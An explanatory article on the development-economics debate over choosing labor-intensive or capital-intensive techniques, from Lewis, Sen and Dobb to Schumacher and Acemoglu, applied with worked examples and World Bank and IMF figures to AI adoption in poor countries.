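# Choice of technique and AI adoption in labor-abundant developing economies

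## What choosing a technique means, and how AI fits

In development economics, the choice of techniques is the question of how much labor and equipment a country should use to make a given product. A technique is a combination of labor, equipment and purchased inputs that yields a given output. For example, the same cloth can be made on handlooms in a hundred homes or on power looms in one mill. Economists argued over the question from the 1950s to the 1970s, when many poor countries were planning their first industries with large populations, little capital and machinery designed elsewhere. Artificial intelligence raises the question again because companies in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China, build the leading AI systems, and firms and governments in poorer countries have to decide which of them to use, for what work and on what terms.

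### One product, two techniques

A factory can mold cement blocks by hand or by machine. Suppose that making a million blocks a year takes 40 workers and $40,000 of molds and mixers by hand, or 10 workers and $120,000 of equipment by machine. Capital intensity, the amount of capital per worker, is then $1,000 by hand and $12,000 by machine. Sand and cement cost the same either way, so the comparison leaves them out.

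Each year the owner pays wages plus a charge on the equipment that covers interest and wear. If the yearly wage is *w* and the charge is a fraction *r* of the equipment's price, the hand works costs 40*w* + 40,000*r* a year and the machine works costs 10*w* + 120,000*r*. The two costs are equal when 30*w* = 80,000*r*, which at a charge of 15 percent means a wage of $400 a year. The hand works is cheaper below that wage, and the machine works is cheaper above it.

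| Situation | Yearly wage | Charge on equipment | Hand works, yearly cost | Machine works, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wage, expensive capital | $300 | 15% | $18,000 | $21,000 |
| Low wage, subsidized loan | $300 | 9% | $15,600 | $13,800 |
| Higher town wage, expensive capital | $450 | 15% | $24,000 | $22,500 |

Economists call the wage and the cost of capital factor prices, and in this simple model they determine which technique the owner chooses. An owner in a rich country who paid wages of $4,000 a year would face costs of $166,000 by hand and $58,000 by machine, which is why engineers there design machines that save labor. In the second row, a subsidized loan leads the owner to choose the machine, although the technology and the number of people looking for work are the same.

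*Technology and employment*, a survey on the United Nations University's website, covers about thirty studies of products that can be made with alternative techniques, among them bread, bricks, textiles and cement blocks in Kenya. Wages and capital costs mattered less to the choice of technique than many other influences. In sugar processing the price of the raw material could matter more, the cost of supervising a large workforce discouraged labor-intensive methods, and firms with a monopoly tended to choose capital-intensive ones.

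### Why a government may count differently

The owner's sum treats the wage as the cost of a worker. For the country as a whole, that can be the wrong number.

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, the economist W. Arthur Lewis (1954) described surplus labor in economies such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, where the population was so large relative to capital and natural resources that in whole sectors an extra worker added little or nothing to output. His examples were dock hands, petty traders, servants and the messengers who sat outside office doors. He thought that halving the number of casual workers would often leave output unchanged. Lewis did not claim that every poor country had surplus labor, and he noted an acute shortage of male labor in parts of Africa and Latin America.

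Lewis uses the family farm to explain why a factory has to pay these workers much more than they add to farm output. Suppose five people share a farm that yields $1,500 a year, so each consumes $300. When one leaves for town, the other four work harder and output falls by only $100. Yet nobody will leave for less than the $300 they get by staying, and town employers have to offer somewhat more, say $450. The firm therefore pays $450 for a worker whose departure costs the country $100 in farm output.

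That $100 is the shadow wage, the cost to society of employing one more worker. At the shadow wage instead of the town wage, the block works' hand technique costs $10,000 a year and the machine costs $19,000. A planner is therefore right to prefer the hand technique, even though the owner, who pays the town wage, is right to buy the machine. Lewis made the same point in general terms: a firm stops hiring when a worker's product falls to the wage, but if labor outside the firm adds nothing, more people "ought to be employed."

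The shadow wage is not always so low. Amartya Sen, the economist most closely associated with the subject, argued that surplus labor has a cost even when the workers produced nothing before they were hired. *An Extension Of Sen's Model Of The Valuation Of Labour*, in the Pakistan Development Review, explains why. New workers spend their wages, so hiring them can raise consumption by more than it raises production, which leaves a country that already saves too little with less to invest. The old debate was mainly about how much weight to give that loss.

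The choice of technique had large consequences for countries choosing their first industries. A planner with $1.2 million for block-making could build 30 hand works, with 1,200 jobs and 30 million blocks a year, or 10 machine works, with 100 jobs and 10 million blocks a year. The machine works would pay far less in wages, so they might leave more to reinvest. In *Choice of Techniques of Production*, Sen (1964) asked which techniques were likely to give "desirable" results in underdeveloped countries. Much of the disagreement was over which result to prefer: output now, jobs now, or growth later.

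In the United Nations (2008) summary of his model, Lewis expected the modern sector to expand until it had absorbed the surplus workers, after which wages would rise with productivity. A contributor to Phenomenal World (2026) argues that the opposite has happened, because capital accumulation keeps producing people whose labor is not needed. Current employment patterns are compatible with that argument. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, nearly 90 percent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Self-employment does not prove that labor is surplus, but Lewis found most surplus labor on farms and in petty trade. Economists call an economy labor-abundant when it has many workers relative to its capital, low wages and widespread underemployment.

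### How a firm buys AI

The AI that most firms now encounter is generative, meaning it produces text, computer code, images or speech in response to a request. It relies on a model, a program whose numerical settings, called parameters or weights, encode what it has learned from data. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models. The World Bank expects the largest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That is more than the annual output of many developing countries, so most of these countries cannot realistically build a frontier model and instead buy access to one.

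The simplest way for a firm to use AI is through a subscription, or a free account, to a chatbot that an employee opens on a phone or computer. The model behind it is usually proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps the weights and sells access. A firm that wants AI inside its own software can instead pay by use. Its program sends data over the internet to a model hosted elsewhere, through a connection called an application programming interface, and gets back the result. The supplier charges by the token, a short segment of text. The price of processing a million tokens with a model about as capable as the first public ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 by late 2024.

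A firm can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and run, such as DeepSeek or Qwen from China, Llama or Gemma from the United States, or Mistral from France. The model itself may cost nothing, but the firm needs computers to run it, owned or rented by the hour, and people who can adapt it. Adapting may mean connecting the model to a database of local documents, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. The most thorough adaptation takes AI engineers and advanced chips, so a free model can still be an expensive technique.

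Small AI is at the cheap end of the range. It consists of narrow or compact models that can run on a phone or laptop, sometimes offline.

However the firm buys AI, it also chooses what the AI will do. Automation uses AI to do a task that a person did before, while augmentation uses it to help a person who still does the task. A call center in Manila might augment its agents with software that listens to customers and suggests answers, or automate the work with a voice system that takes the calls. Both systems might run on the same model from the same supplier.

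Augmentation does not guarantee jobs. In one customer-support operation that the World Bank cites, an AI assistant raised agents' output by 15 percent. With the same number of calls to answer, that center would need about 13 percent fewer agents. Unless lower costs bring in more business, employment falls. Where trained people are scarce, AI can instead expand services. A junior agricultural officer with an AI adviser can take on some of an agronomist's work, giving farmers advice they would otherwise not get.

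### What has changed since the power loom

The buyer of a power loom in the 1950s had to pay the full price upfront, usually in foreign currency. A business can use AI without owning the capital. It pays a running charge to use data centers whose owners spread the cost over customers around the world, so a shop with five employees can use the same model as a bank.

This weakens the old reason for expecting poor countries to use labor-intensive techniques. In the block works, low wages protected jobs because equipment was expensive and an owner had to pay for all of it. An AI fee is small, falls from year to year and requires no loan, so automating may be worthwhile at wages far below those that would have justified a machine. The firm also bears the costs of fitting the system into its work, checking its output and dealing with its mistakes.

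When capital is no longer the obvious shortage, whether a technique benefits the country depends on what else is scarce. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $1,500 a year with a foreign AI service that costs $1,000. The firm saves $500. If the clerk can then find only casual work that adds $400 to national output, the country has sent $1,000 abroad and gained $400, so it is $600 worse off. If the firm instead replaces an accountant whom another firm hires at once for the same $1,500, the country is $500 better off. A government short of foreign exchange would give the $1,000 more weight in either case. The loss is larger during any time the displaced worker spends without work.

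The World Bank stresses the shortage of skills. Training a physician takes almost a decade, and a country that starts expanding its professional workforce now will wait a generation for the full results. AI can take over some expert tasks, or let less trained people do them, much sooner. Lewis considered skilled labor only a "quasi-bottleneck" because anyone with capital would soon pay for training. He thought the lasting limits were capital and natural resources. Many poor countries have had too few doctors and agronomists for seventy years, which is evidence against his "soon" but does not show that AI will fill the gap.

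Electricity and internet connections can be scarcer than either. According to the World Bank, fewer than half of people in low-income countries have electricity, and about a quarter have internet access. AI users need a charged device and a signal even if the supplier's data center is on another continent. Firms in the Bank's surveys most often gave lack of knowledge and high cost as their reasons for not using AI.

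### Who uses AI in 2026

The best comparable figures come from the World Bank's 2026 survey of formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. Among small firms (5 to 19 workers), 17 percent in the six developing countries used an AI chatbot, against 24 percent in the United States. Among all firms, the figures were 20 and 34 percent. For AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, and AI that automates a firm's processes, they were 10 and 24 percent. Both gaps among all firms are 14 points, but American firms were 1.7 times as likely to use a chatbot and 2.4 times as likely to use agents or process automation.

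On a looser measure, the share of firms that had ever started using any AI, Kenya and Nigeria went from under 5 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2025, matching the United States. This measure counts a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as one that used AI to rebuild its accounts department. The survey also leaves out informal and very small businesses, where most people work. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that a 2025 survey by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, likewise found some AI use in roughly 40 percent of more than 2,200 firms. Those firms were hardly typical, since all had the backing of the corporation or of investment funds in its portfolio.

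The gap is much wider among individuals. The World Bank estimates that almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT by April 2025. In lower-middle-income countries the share was 4.7 percent, and in the poorest group it was only 0.7 percent. These estimates are based on web traffic and may overstate use in rich countries, where one person often has several devices.

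The most direct evidence on which kinds of work use AI comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026). Fan and Nguyen took samples of conversations with Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, up to February 2026. Each sample had about a million conversations, which they matched to occupations to build an index of how concentrated AI use is in a country's better-paid jobs. Zero means that use is spread across occupations in proportion to employment, and a value near 1 means that almost all of it is in the best-paid jobs. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5 percent of Tanzania's workers are in professional occupations, so the farmers, laborers and service workers who make up most of its labor force were barely using AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index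 fell in 53 of 110 countries.

Fan and Nguyen also valued the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4 percent of their combined output. Other assumptions give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. These figures measure the wage cost of the hours saved, not extra output. The data cover only web chats with a single provider, exclude China, and come from users who have been disproportionately software engineers, so the exact scores are less reliable than the large gap between rich and poor countries.

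For now, AI in the poorest countries is mostly a tool for scarce professionals and has barely affected the work of the majority. Economists and governments disagree about what to do next, largely along the lines of the old debate. Some would adopt the most productive technique available, even where it employs fewer people, and count on the extra output to fund investment and later jobs. Others would favor techniques that use abundant labor, including AI that helps less trained workers do more. A more cautious group would delay automation where displaced workers have no better work to move to. Some would accept a less capable system or a slower start to limit dependence on foreign suppliers who can raise prices or cut off access.

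## The case for the most productive technique

Economists who favored the most productive technique based their case on saving. A poor country can build new factories only from its reinvestible surplus, the output left after it has paid its workers and met its other costs. Galenson and Leibenstein (1955), in *Investment Criteria, Productivity, and Economic Development*, and Dobb (1967), in *Economic growth in underdeveloped countries*, argued that a planner should choose the techniques that yield the largest surplus. These techniques usually employ fewer people at first, but a larger surplus pays for more new factories each year, and these economists expected the factories eventually to employ more people than labor-intensive techniques would have.

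Maurice Dobb, a Marxist economist at Cambridge, argued against the view, then common in United Nations reports and American textbooks, that a country short of capital should spread it thinly, giving many farm workers spades instead of giving a few workers tractors. He accepted that spades would create more jobs and raise output more in the first year. But he objected that this reasoning takes the amount of investment as given, when this year's technique helps determine how much the country can invest next year. He pointed to two shortages that Soviet planners faced in the late 1920s. Farmers sold too little food to feed a growing industrial workforce, and there was too little steel, fuel and building material to equip new factories. Workers with spades eat most of what they add to the harvest, so they do little to relieve either shortage.

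Dobb would have raised capital intensity only to the point where building better machines took as much labor as they saved. He also thought that only large countries, such as India and China, or groups of small ones, should give priority to making their own machinery.

The American economists Walter Galenson and Harvey Leibenstein reached a similar rule from a different goal. According to Enger (1962), in *Investment criteria in economic development*, they wanted to maximize output per head at some future date. For each technique, they would start with output per worker, subtract workers' consumption and the cost of repairing and replacing equipment, and allow for gains from better skills and health. They also allowed for births and deaths, since a growing population must share equipment among more people. They called the result the reinvestment quotient, and it led them to judge techniques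 by output per worker, while their opponents used output per unit of capital.

### Two techniques over twenty-two years

Suppose a planner has a budget of 1,000 and the yearly wage is 5. Technique A needs 10 of capital per worker, and each worker produces 8 a year. Technique B needs 50 of capital per worker, and each produces 25. With A, the budget employs 100 workers, who produce 800 and earn 500, leaving a surplus of 300. With B, it employs 20 workers, who produce 500 and earn 100, leaving a surplus of 400.

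Capital, output and employment grow by 30 percent a year with A and 40 percent with B if the planner reinvests the whole surplus in the same technique every year.

| Year | Output, A | Output, B | Workers, A | Workers, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| 7 | 5,020 | 5,271 | 627 | 211 |
| 15 | 40,949 | 77,784 | 5,119 | 3,111 |
| 22 | 256,947 | 819,949 | 32,118 | 32,798 |

B's annual output exceeds A's from year 7, but B does not employ more people than A until year 22. Workers spend their wages and the rest of output goes into new equipment, so workers' consumption follows employment. In year 7, B's workers together consume only a third as much as A's would. A planner who cares about output ten years ahead should choose B, while one who cares about jobs or consumption fifteen years ahead should choose A.

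Amartya Sen expressed this dependence on the time horizon in a simple model, which Enger reproduces. Let *x* be the number of workers per machine and *f*(*x*) the grain that a machine and its workers produce in a year. The wage is one unit of grain, and one worker can build a machine in a year, so a machine also costs one unit. Each machine then yields a surplus of *f*(*x*) − *x*. Starting from an initial surplus *S*, output in year *n* is

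*Y*ₙ = *S* · *f*(*x*) · [1 + *f*(*x*) − *x*]ⁿ⁻¹

If only the first year counts, the bracketed term disappears, and the planner should add workers to each machine until an extra worker adds no output. The further ahead the planner looks, the more the bracketed term matters, and the best number of workers per machine falls toward the point where an extra worker adds output equal to the wage.

Marglin points out in *The Rate of Interest and the Value of Capital with Unlimited Supplies* that the long-horizon rule is the one a private owner follows. In the cement-block example, a planner following it would count the full town wage, as the owner does, instead of the shadow wage, because new workers spend what they earn.

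Dobb thought the wait for more jobs and consumption would be short. He cited an example by the Soviet economist A. I. Notkin in which one country keeps investing 20 percent of its income and another starts at 20 percent and raises the share by one point each year. Consumption per head is higher in the second country by the eighth year. Dobb conceded that the wait would be longer if the example allowed a realistic time for new plants to come into production. Notkin's two countries also start with the same consumption, whereas a planner who picks B over A gives up four-fifths of the wage bill at the start.

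### India's second five-year plan

The best-known application of this reasoning is India's second five-year plan, which ran from 1956 to 1961. Its main designer, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, focused more on which industries should come first than on which machines a factory should use. He gave priority to steel, machinery and other capital goods so that India could later equip its own factories.

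A simplified version of his model shows the trade-off. Suppose a country invests 100 a year, and each 100 invested in any industry adds 30 to yearly output. If a third of investment goes into industries making capital goods, their output grows by 10 percent a year, and so does investment. Consumer goods output rises by 20 in the first year. If half of investment goes into capital goods, investment grows by 15 percent a year, but consumer goods output rises by only 15 in the first year. Consumption with the larger share is lower for the first eleven years and higher from the twelfth.

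The plan directed scarce capital to heavy industry and relied on handlooms and other household industries to supply consumer goods and jobs. In effect, India used something like technique B for steel and something like technique A for cloth.

Later models added foreign exchange. The economic historian Amiya Kumar Bagchi, writing in the Indian magazine *Frontline* after Sen won the Nobel prize in 1998, describes one that Sen built with K. N. Raj. In an example, a country that needs fertilizer but can export little has three options. It can import the fertilizer, import machines that make fertilizer, or import what it needs to build such machines itself. Raj and Sen found that the third option gives the fastest long-run growth, but that a shortage of intermediate goods, such as raw materials for the new plants, could delay the benefits.

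Marglin cites estimates that India had 5.3 million unemployed people when the plan began and would have 12 million by 1966, an increase of more than 8 percent a year, while the population grew by about 2 percent a year. These figures weaken Dobb's claim that the conflict between growth and employment would soon disappear. But they do not show that another plan would have created more jobs, and the ten years they cover are well within the wait that the two-technique example implies.

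### What the surplus argument assumes

The example's conclusion depends on several assumptions, the most important being that workers save nothing. If they saved a quarter of their wages, A and B would each have 425 a year to invest (300 of surplus and 125 of workers' savings for A, 400 and 25 for B). The two would grow at the same rate, and A would always employ five times as many people as B.

The conflict between output and growth arises mainly where people work for wages. Sen (1959), in *The Choice of Agricultural Techniques in Underdeveloped Countries*, observed that in countries like India, families do most of the farming with their own labor. The conflict need not arise on these farms. A household with a larger harvest can eat part of it and save the rest, so the technique that yields the most output now also yields the most saving.

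A government could also collect that quarter of wages as tax and invest it. Sen later made this his central point about the debate, arguing, as Bagchi reports, that the choice of techniques was a problem only because developing countries saved too little. A country that can raise its saving directly does not need to hold down employment to do it. Marglin's analysis leads to the same conclusion, since a government with full control over saving should pick the technique with the most output per unit of capital.

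Critics reply that most governments lack that control. Marglin argued that people with jobs outnumber the unemployed even in economies with a large labor surplus, and will resist taxes or inflation that cut their real wages. He added that workers hired because of the extra investment soon join the resistance, since they now help pay for that investment. He cited postwar Poland, where the government's attempt to hold down consumption caused a political reaction that slowed development. The UN Centre for Industrial Development's *Choice of Capital Intensity in Operational Planning for Under-Developed Countries* (1962) similarly states that the conflict between present consumption and future output depends on how much control a government has over real wages.

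The reply has force, but its supporters have to assume that a state too weak to tax workers can still ensure that the owners of capital invest everything they earn. In the example, B's surplus is 80 percent of output, whereas by Dobb's own figures India was investing about 7 percent of its national income and the Soviet Union 27 percent. Dobb also quoted the economist Paul Baran's complaint that the upper classes, bureaucracies and armies of poor countries used up much of the surplus. If B's owners invest less than three-quarters of their surplus while A's owners invest all of theirs, B never catches up. If both invest only a tenth of their surplus, A grows by 3 percent a year and B by 4 percent, and B overtakes A in output in year 49 and in employment in year 167.

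The planner also has to be able to turn the surplus into machines. If local workshops can make the simple tools for technique A but B's equipment has to be imported, B's surplus adds to capacity only as fast as the country earns or borrows foreign currency. India ran short of foreign exchange in 1957, soon after the second plan began. Dobb and Mahalanobis proposed building a domestic machinery industry, but that takes years, during which the country still needs foreign currency to buy machines.

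A country can sometimes get more from the equipment it already has. The UN Centre for Industrial Development cited an estimate from India that, among plants with hand-fed machines, a well-managed plant running three shifts, seven days a week, produced about six times as much as a badly managed plant running one shift with the same equipment. The well-managed plant also employed up to five times as many people. Differences this large can matter more than the choice between two machines, and they depend on management, which the two-technique example leaves out.

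Finally, the example assumes an endless supply of workers at a wage of 5. Suppose the country has only 10,000 surplus workers. Technique A employs all of them in year 18 and B in year 19, so B never employs more people than A while surplus labor lasts. After that, wages rise, as Lewis expected, and labor-saving machines become worthwhile anyway. Adding factory workers also brings other costs, including housing and schools. The UN Centre for Industrial Development concluded that experience did not support the assumption that labor would keep flowing in at an unchanged real wage.

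Even if every assumption held, the planner would still have to decide how much weight to give the future. Marglin objected that the maximum-growth rule sacrifices present consumption no matter how poor people are now or how distant the benefit is. He derived a compromise in which employment expands past the point where the last worker's product equals the wage but stops before that product falls to zero.

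Sen argued that saving can be low even when people are not short-sighted. They may be willing to save for future generations if others do the same, but not alone, because one person's saving makes little difference. He called this the isolation paradox. It supports a collective decision to save more, which a government could carry out through taxes as well as through its choice of techniques.

He also distrusted the surplus as a measure. In an unequal country, prices reflect what richer people can pay, so a technique may show a large surplus because it makes goods that few people can afford. Bagchi quotes Sen's reply to those who wanted a single rule, which was that any complexity in the approach came from the complexity of the real world.

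Advocates of growth could accept most of this and still prefer B for a particular industry. The surplus argument is sound if the government cannot tax, the owners reinvest, machines are available and labor will be plentiful for decades. Whether those conditions hold is an empirical question in each country, and even when they all do, additional jobs take a long time to appear.

### Urgency in the case for AI

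The World Bank also argues that a slow start is harmful, but for different reasons. In the foreword to the *World Development Report 2026*, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, warns developing countries against watching AI "from the sidelines" and compares it with steam power. Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century. In the Bank's account, the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were often those that had built the necessary infrastructure and skills and quickly found uses for the technologies, rather than those that invented them.

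The Bank's growth estimates are more modest than its historical comparison. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries. After ten years, their output would be about 8 percent larger than without AI. In advanced economies, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. Developing countries would still grow faster, but by 1.3 points a year instead of 2.9, so they would catch up more slowly.

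The World Bank treats this as a reason for developing countries to adopt AI quickly. It attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains between advanced and developing economies to wider adoption in advanced economies, which poorer countries could match. The remaining third would persist even if they did, because fewer people in developing countries do work in which AI is useful. The Bank also estimates that, even in the worst case, developing countries would grow faster than they did in the early 2020s.

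Dobb and the Bank both measure the harm of a slow start in years of lost growth. But Dobb asked the present generation to accept fewer jobs, while the Bank thinks this sacrifice is largely unnecessary. It estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries, and could assist people in another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. In the two-technique example, assisting workers with AI is like giving A's 100 workers a better tool at little extra cost. Output rises, nobody loses a job, and the planner does not have to choose between jobs now and growth later.

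Galenson and Leibenstein expected growth to come from reinvested profits, whereas the Bank expects it to come from knowledge, as farmers, nurses and small businesses get advice that was previously scarce or expensive. The Bank recommends spreading small AI applications widely across the economy rather than making large investments in a few firms, which is closer to the advice of Dobb's opponents than to Dobb's. Reinvested profits matter most when capital is the main shortage, so the old argument applies less to a chatbot subscription than to a steel mill.

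The Bank's position therefore depends on its forecast that few people will lose work. The forecast applies to generative AI and the present mix of jobs, and the World Bank says that AI's effects will depend partly on whether it spreads to manual tasks. The gains may also be uneven. In Kenya, an AI assistant that advised small businesses over WhatsApp helped only those that were already doing well. If displacement were much larger than forecast, the Bank would need an argument like Dobb's for accepting it. That argument would depend on whether firms invested their wage savings at home and how much of those savings they paid to foreign suppliers.

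In *The real choice confronting developing countries*, Venkatesan (2026) accepts more displacement. Ravi Venkatesan is an Indian executive who chairs the Global Energy Alliance for People and Planet and sits on the boards of Hitachi and the software company ServiceNow. Most of his argument concerns people who would keep their present work. Street vendors can use AI to predict what customers will buy, and farmers can use it for agronomic advice. He claims that farmers with digital advisers can raise their productivity by 30 percent on average, and that a vegetable vendor can double her earnings in 18 months. He gives no source for either figure. He also warns that e-commerce platforms could take the gains through high fees, leaving the vendor no better off.

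Venkatesan comes closest to the surplus argument when he discusses factories. He writes that a garment factory that once needed 500 workers can now manage with 50 by using AI to inspect cloth, plan production and organize deliveries. He expects the other 450 to find work because more productive factories will cut their costs, expand and create jobs at suppliers and distributors. For employment to recover fully, each remaining factory job would have to support nine new ones elsewhere, or the factory would have to sell ten times as much.

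Dobb's reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long that might take. If each of the 450 workers earned $1,500 a year, the factory would save $675,000 a year. If AI cost nothing, the owner invested all the savings at home, and each new job needed $10,000 of capital, the savings would create about 67 jobs a year and replace those lost in about seven years. If half of the savings went to foreign clothing buyers as lower prices, replacing the jobs would take more than 13 years, unless the lower prices brought in many more orders. Venkatesan counts on lower prices to expand sales, but a factory can't invest the money it gives up by lowering prices.

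## The case for techniques that use abundant labor

Dobb's opponents doubted that a poor country could leave most of its workers underemployed while it waited for the surplus to grow. They asked how many people the country's capital could equip now, and why the machinery on sale suited so few of them.

### When every machine needs a fixed crew

In the mid-1950s the economist Richard Eckaus worked out how a country can have unemployment that lower wages would not cure. He considered industries with only one or two ways to make a product, each requiring a fixed number of workers per machine. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and $1 million of capital, and the only known technique needs $2,000 of equipment per worker. The country can employ 500 people. Lower wages would not help the other 500, because there are no machines for them to use. Eckaus (1954), in *Further Considerations of Fixed-Coefficient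 Models*, called this unemployment "technological" to distinguish it from unemployment due to weak demand.

He added that a sufficiently labor-intensive process would remove the problem. Suppose engineers develop a second technique that needs only $500 of equipment per worker. With 333 people using the first technique and 667 using the second, the country employs everyone and uses all its capital. If a worker produces $1,000 a year with the first technique and $400 with the second, total output rises from $500,000 to $600,000. If the second technique yields only $200 per worker, output falls to about $467,000. Below $250 per worker, the second technique produces less per dollar of equipment than the first, so the country gains jobs but loses output.

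Economists disagreed about whether real labor-intensive techniques were efficient. Eckaus's best-known statement of the problem was *The factor proportions problem in underdeveloped areas* (1955). According to Kaplinsky (2009), in *Schumacher Meets Schumpeter*, Eckaus and others came to argue that the efficient techniques were overwhelmingly capital-intensive, because high-wage countries did most of the research. In the extreme case, labor-intensive methods need more capital as well as more workers to make the same output, so a planner has no real choice of technique. In contrast, Howard Pack, in *The Employment-Output Trade-off in LDC's*, used data on individual firms, counted only the efficient ones, and still found much more room to substitute labor for equipment than most earlier studies had.

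### What a workplace costs

The economist E. F. Schumacher, the best-known advocate of simpler technology, classified techniques by the cost of equipping one workplace. In *Small is Beautiful* (1973), he called a poor country's traditional tools a $1 technology and a rich country's equipment a $1,000 technology, using the figures as symbols. He wanted engineers to develop a $100 "intermediate technology", far more productive than traditional tools and far cheaper than modern equipment.

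*Unemployment and Productivity (Guide to Chapter 14)*, from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, reproduces Schumacher's calculations for India. He thought India would be lucky to spend 5 percent of its £15 billion national income, or £750 million a year, on creating jobs. That would pay for 5 million workplaces a year at £150 each, 500,000 at £1,500, or only 150,000 at £5,000 (Schumacher wrote 170,000). Marglin cites forecasts that India would have 12 million unemployed by 1966. At £750 million a year, equipping that many people would take less than two and a half years at £150 each and 80 years at £5,000.

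Schumacher also explained why expensive technology would not spread unaided. In rich countries, equipping a workplace cost about as much as a worker earned in a year, so someone who saved a month's earnings every year could buy one in 12 years. Where a workplace cost ten years' earnings, saving at that rate would take 120 years. Villagers could not copy a modern factory, and its products would put traditional workshops out of business faster than modern industry could hire their workers.

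Schumacher conceded that spreading capital thinly might produce less at first, but he thought people learn the value of their time only once they earn something from it, and that output would then grow. Dobb would have answered that new workers eat most of what they add. Schumacher argued that they also buy clothes and household goods, which local workshops could make with the same simple tools, so one person's wages would pay for another's job. But he acknowledged that if local producers could not meet the extra demand, workers would spend the money on imports and the country would run short of foreign currency.

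Schumacher also counted workplaces without counting what they produce. If £150 of tools adds less to output than £150 spent on part of a modern plant, the fund creates jobs at the expense of output, as in Eckaus's example. The case for intermediate technology therefore depended on someone inventing good, cheap tools. In 1964 Schumacher helped found the Intermediate Technology Development Group to do so. According to Kaplinsky, its ideas influenced charities and some aid agencies but few of the firms and ministries that decided where money went. Many scientists and officials in poor countries suspected that the movement was a plan to keep their countries poor. Eckaus also criticized it in a 1987 article subtitled "The Movement Has Only A Few Clothes On."

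### Machines designed for richer customers

The development economist Frances Stewart recalls in *AT then and now* (2022) that developed countries did 96 percent of the world's research and development in the 1970s. Newly independent countries imported most of their technology, often through foreign companies that also supplied the finance and managers. The resulting factories made Western products, mainly for local elites, and employed few people. In 1970 industry provided 7 percent of jobs in Ethiopia, 14 percent in Ghana and 15 percent in India.

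Part of the reason is that a technique usually comes with a particular product. A small-town soap boiler can make more soap by hiring more people, but branded detergent powder needs a chemical plant, technicians to run it and enough customers to keep it busy. Once consumers want the detergent, the country has in effect chosen the plant, and often its owner, since a multinational company holds the brand and the process. Kaplinsky notes that detergent may also be cheaper than traditional soap and wash better, so a government that protects soap makers may be making poor households pay for that protection.

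Stewart (1977), in *Appropriate Technology*, considered the term ambiguous. She quoted the economist David Morawetz, who defined appropriate techniques as those that make the best use of a country's resources, with labor and capital valued at shadow prices. By that standard, the cement-block works should mold its blocks by hand, because the hand technique is cheaper at the shadow wage of $100. But which technique is cheaper can change as engineers improve one and neglect the other.

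Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *A New View of Technological Change* (1969). They argued that technical progress is mostly local, because a firm learns about the technique it uses. Economists had usually assumed that progress improves every technique at once. Suppose that engineers in rich countries repeatedly find ways to make the same million blocks with a fifth less labor and a fifth less equipment, while nobody improves the hand mold. The hand works still needs 40 workers and $40,000 of equipment, and the yearly charge on equipment is still 15 percent.

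| Rounds of improvement | Workers in the machine works | Equipment in the machine works | Yearly wage above which the machine is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $120,000 | $400 |
| 1 | 8 | $96,000 | $263 |
| 3 | 5.1 | $61,440 | $92 |
| 5 | 3.3 | $39,322 | any wage |

After one round of improvements to the machine, an owner who pays $300 a year would switch to it. After three, the machine is cheaper even at the shadow wage, so a planner would switch too. After five, the machine works needs less equipment and fewer people than the hand works, which is the extreme case Kaplinsky describes. If engineers had improved the hand mold at the same rate, the dividing wage would have stayed at $400. The lack of efficient labor-using techniques may therefore be a result of past research rather than an engineering limit.

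Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti applied similar reasoning to skills in *Productivity Differences* (2001). In their model, inventors in rich countries design technology for the skilled workers who are plentiful there, since that is where they can sell it. Poorer countries can use the same inventions, but less skilled workers have to do many of the tasks, and they produce less. A large gap in output per worker can then persist even if every country has access to every technology. Acemoglu and Zilibotti calculated that this mismatch could account for a large part of the actual gap. In the model, inventors would design more for poor countries if they could earn more there, for example if those countries enforced patents.

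Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found the most direct evidence in agriculture. A seed bred to resist one country's pests may do badly where the pests are different. Breeders have worked much harder to protect maize from the western corn rootworm, which damages American fields, than from the maize stalk borer, which damages African ones. Moscona and Sastry found that the more a crop's pests and diseases differed between two countries, the fewer new varieties of it passed from one to the other. Countries also produced less of the crops whose local pests were least like those in the leading research countries. Because Moscona and Sastry compared crops within the same country, a country's general poverty or bad government cannot explain the pattern.

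Their evidence supports the general idea that technology suits the place that pays for it, but it is less informative about labor. A seed that resists the wrong pest fails, whereas a labor-saving machine can work well in a poor country and still be the wrong choice because it creates so few jobs.

### AI as inappropriate technology

Acemoglu extended the argument to AI in a 2020 article for Project Syndicate, calling labor-replacing AI a classic example of "inappropriate technology." A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, were directing AI research toward automating tasks, while the main economic advantage of most developing countries was still cheap labor. Rich countries had no reason to invest in labor-intensive methods, so he expected new technology to favor poor countries less and less.

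Acemoglu wanted AI developers to work instead on teaching, health care and advice for farmers and small manufacturers. That would require rich-country governments to redirect research at home and developing countries to make their own plans for AI, as they had for crops in the Green Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s. The rice variety IR8, for example, came from a cross of Indonesian and Taiwanese plants at an institute in the Philippines. American foundations helped pay for the Green Revolution, but in his account most of the intellectual leadership came from developing countries.

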